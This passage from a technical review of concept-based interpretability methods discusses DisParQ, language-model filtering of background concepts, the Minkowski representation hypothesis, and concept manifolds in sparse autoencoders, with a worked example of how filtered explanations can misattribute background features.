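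However, much of the information in DisParQ's description of an image lies outside the concepts that a reader sees. By the paper's formula, a description takes up to 5,792 bits, of which 160 identify the 16 concepts, 4,096 give their positions and 1,536 give their attributes. In one experiment, removing the attributes lowered accuracy by 12.2 points. Each concept also has its own set of attribute codes, so the code for a yellow wheel has no built-in connection to the code for a yellow door. If a network used yellow as a single shared concept, the description would not show it.

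The concepts match object parts well. On PartImageNet, a set of photographs with outlined object parts, DisParQ was best among the methods trained without class labels on seven of ten measures. In a study, 120 participants saw a concept and chose the matching region from four in a new image. They were right 69 per cent of the time for DisParQ, 60 per cent for PIP-Net and 53 per cent for CFM, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. These results are good evidence that people can recognise the concepts, but weaker evidence that DINOv2 itself divides images this way, because the training encourages the same kind of regions that score well on the part measures.

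Pardyl and colleagues also acknowledge that the evidence for a region's concept can come from outside the region, since DINOv2's features contain information from elsewhere in the image. The method is even less suited to properties of the whole image. It discards the register tokens, where DINOv2 has concepts for lighting and motion blur, and a position assigned to "wheel" can't also have the concept "blurred". Any such information that survives must be in the attributes.

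### Filtering out the background

*Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) restored human alignment in a stronger form, by using a language model to choose which discovered concepts a classifier may use. The method first trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image features. A multimodal model describes the images that most strongly activate each concept, and a language model condenses the descriptions into candidate names, such as "orange legs and feet". The language model then scores the candidates, and is told to give high scores only to visible, distinguishing features that are "free of shortcuts (e.g., concepts describing the background)". The method discards candidates with low scores.

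An algorithm selects from the rest the names whose CLIP text vectors best reconstruct the image features. The method then describes each image as a weighted sum of a few of these vectors, drops the remainder, and trains a linear classifier on these sums. Its average accuracy over 11 data sets was 86.97 per cent, compared with 87.38 per cent for a linear classifier on CLIP's full features.

The filter removes names, but it doesn't remove the background from the image features that the remaining names have to reconstruct. Suppose the text vectors are "ridged shell" = (1, 0) and "beach" = (0.6, 0.8), and the features of a turtle photograph are 3 units of shell plus 2 of beach:

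3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 1.6)

If the language model rejects "beach", the best fit with shell alone is 4.2 units. The explanation then attributes to the shell 1.2 units that came from the beach, and leaves out the remaining (0, 1.6). The selection algorithm picks names that reduce such remainders, so a permitted name like "sandy colouring" might account for some of it. A reader would see a list of sensible turtle features and conclude that the classifier doesn't use the beach.

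The high accuracy doesn't show whether this happens. Accuracy would be high if backgrounds contributed little to these tasks, but also if concepts named for something else still included the backgrounds' contribution. Moving the objects to new backgrounds would help distinguish the two cases. If the score for "ridged shell" changed when only the beach was changed, the name would be misleading.

Gong and colleagues also asked 39 volunteers to rate explanations, and the filtered ones got the highest ratings. One question was whether the explanation had a causal relationship to the prediction. But the volunteers saw only the image, the prediction and the top concepts, so they could judge whether a cause was plausible but not whether the classifier used it. A background concept will tend to get a low rating on this question even when it is the true reason for the prediction.

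Filtering can still be a good way to improve a classifier, as long as the excluded information stays out. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao and colleagues removed background concepts after using the dictionary to measure all the concept amounts, so the bird concepts couldn't absorb the amounts assigned to "beach". For an audit, it is safer to keep the shortcuts in the explanation and mark them as undesirable, which a language model could do.

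### Concepts as regions

All these methods represent a concept by a single vector. Sparse autoencoders rest on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that an activation is a sum of a few directions from a large set of nearly perpendicular ones. *Into the Rabbit Hull*, the study of DINOv2 that described Elsewhere concepts, also gives reasons to doubt this hypothesis. Fel and colleagues found that the directions in their dictionary were more similar than the hypothesis predicts. Some pairs pointed in opposite directions and seemed to represent the two ends of one property. The tokens of a single image also formed a connected, low-dimensional set, even after the researchers removed position information.

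They propose the Minkowski representation hypothesis instead. It says that a token is a sum of several weighted averages, each taken over a few typical examples called archetypes. For example:

token = (0.9 rabbit + 0.1 fox) + (0.8 brown + 0.2 grey) + fluffy

The weights within each pair of brackets add up to 1. In the linear picture, the amount of "rabbit" can grow without limit. Here it can't exceed 1, and more rabbit means less fox. A concept is then a bounded region around an archetype, and pushing an activation ever further in the "rabbit" direction would eventually take it outside the region that the network normally uses. (The name comes from the Minkowski sum, the set of all points reached by adding a point from one region to a point from another.)

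The idea fits how transformers work, since each attention head produces a weighted average of vectors and the layer adds up their results. But those vectors change with the image, and other operations follow the attention step, so this doesn't prove that the final tokens are averages of fixed archetypes. The observations about DINOv2 could also have other explanations, such as concepts that often occur together. Even if the hypothesis is true, the archetypes are hard to identify, because adding the same vector to every animal archetype and subtracting it from every colour archetype would leave all the tokens unchanged.

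### Concepts as curved surfaces

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) make a related proposal in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They found that when a concept's values vary continuously, its activations often lie on a curved line or surface with few dimensions, which they call a manifold. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week form a loop, and colours form a bowl-shaped surface arranged by hue and lightness. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" activations to that of "Thursday", the model's predictions also changed gradually, which suggests that the model uses the shape. They describe the word "manifold" as "partly convention" and "partly hope", since real activations may not meet the strict mathematical definition.

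A sparse autoencoder can represent the loop of days in two ways. A small group of directions can cover the whole loop, combined in different amounts for each day, or separate directions can each cover one stretch of it. The researchers call the second way tiling. They found that real autoencoders tend to mix the two, using many partly redundant directions. The reconstruction still contains the days, but no single direction shows that they form a loop.

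This could also explain why dictionaries differ between training runs. Two runs may divide the same loop at different points, and both divisions can be valid. The low similarity between separately trained TopK dictionaries could then mean that single directions were the wrong thing to compare.

Tiling could also split a shared concept, such as wheels, among directions that look class-specific. This is speculative for images, since Bhalla and colleagues tested language models and artificial data.

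They suggest looking for groups of directions after training. Their method measures which concepts tend to be active together and which tend to exclude each other, and assigns each pair a positive or negative connection strength. Exclusion matters because directions that cover different parts of the same surface are rarely active together. On artificial data, the resulting groups matched the true surfaces. The researchers warn that the method is less reliable in real models, where one direction may belong to several surfaces.

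Grouping would keep the sums exact in a classifier such as FaCT, whose concept contributions add up exactly to each logit. If four wheel directions contributed 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 to the "school bus" logit, the group would contribute 1.6. A reader could then treat wheels as one concept, provided the four directions belong together.
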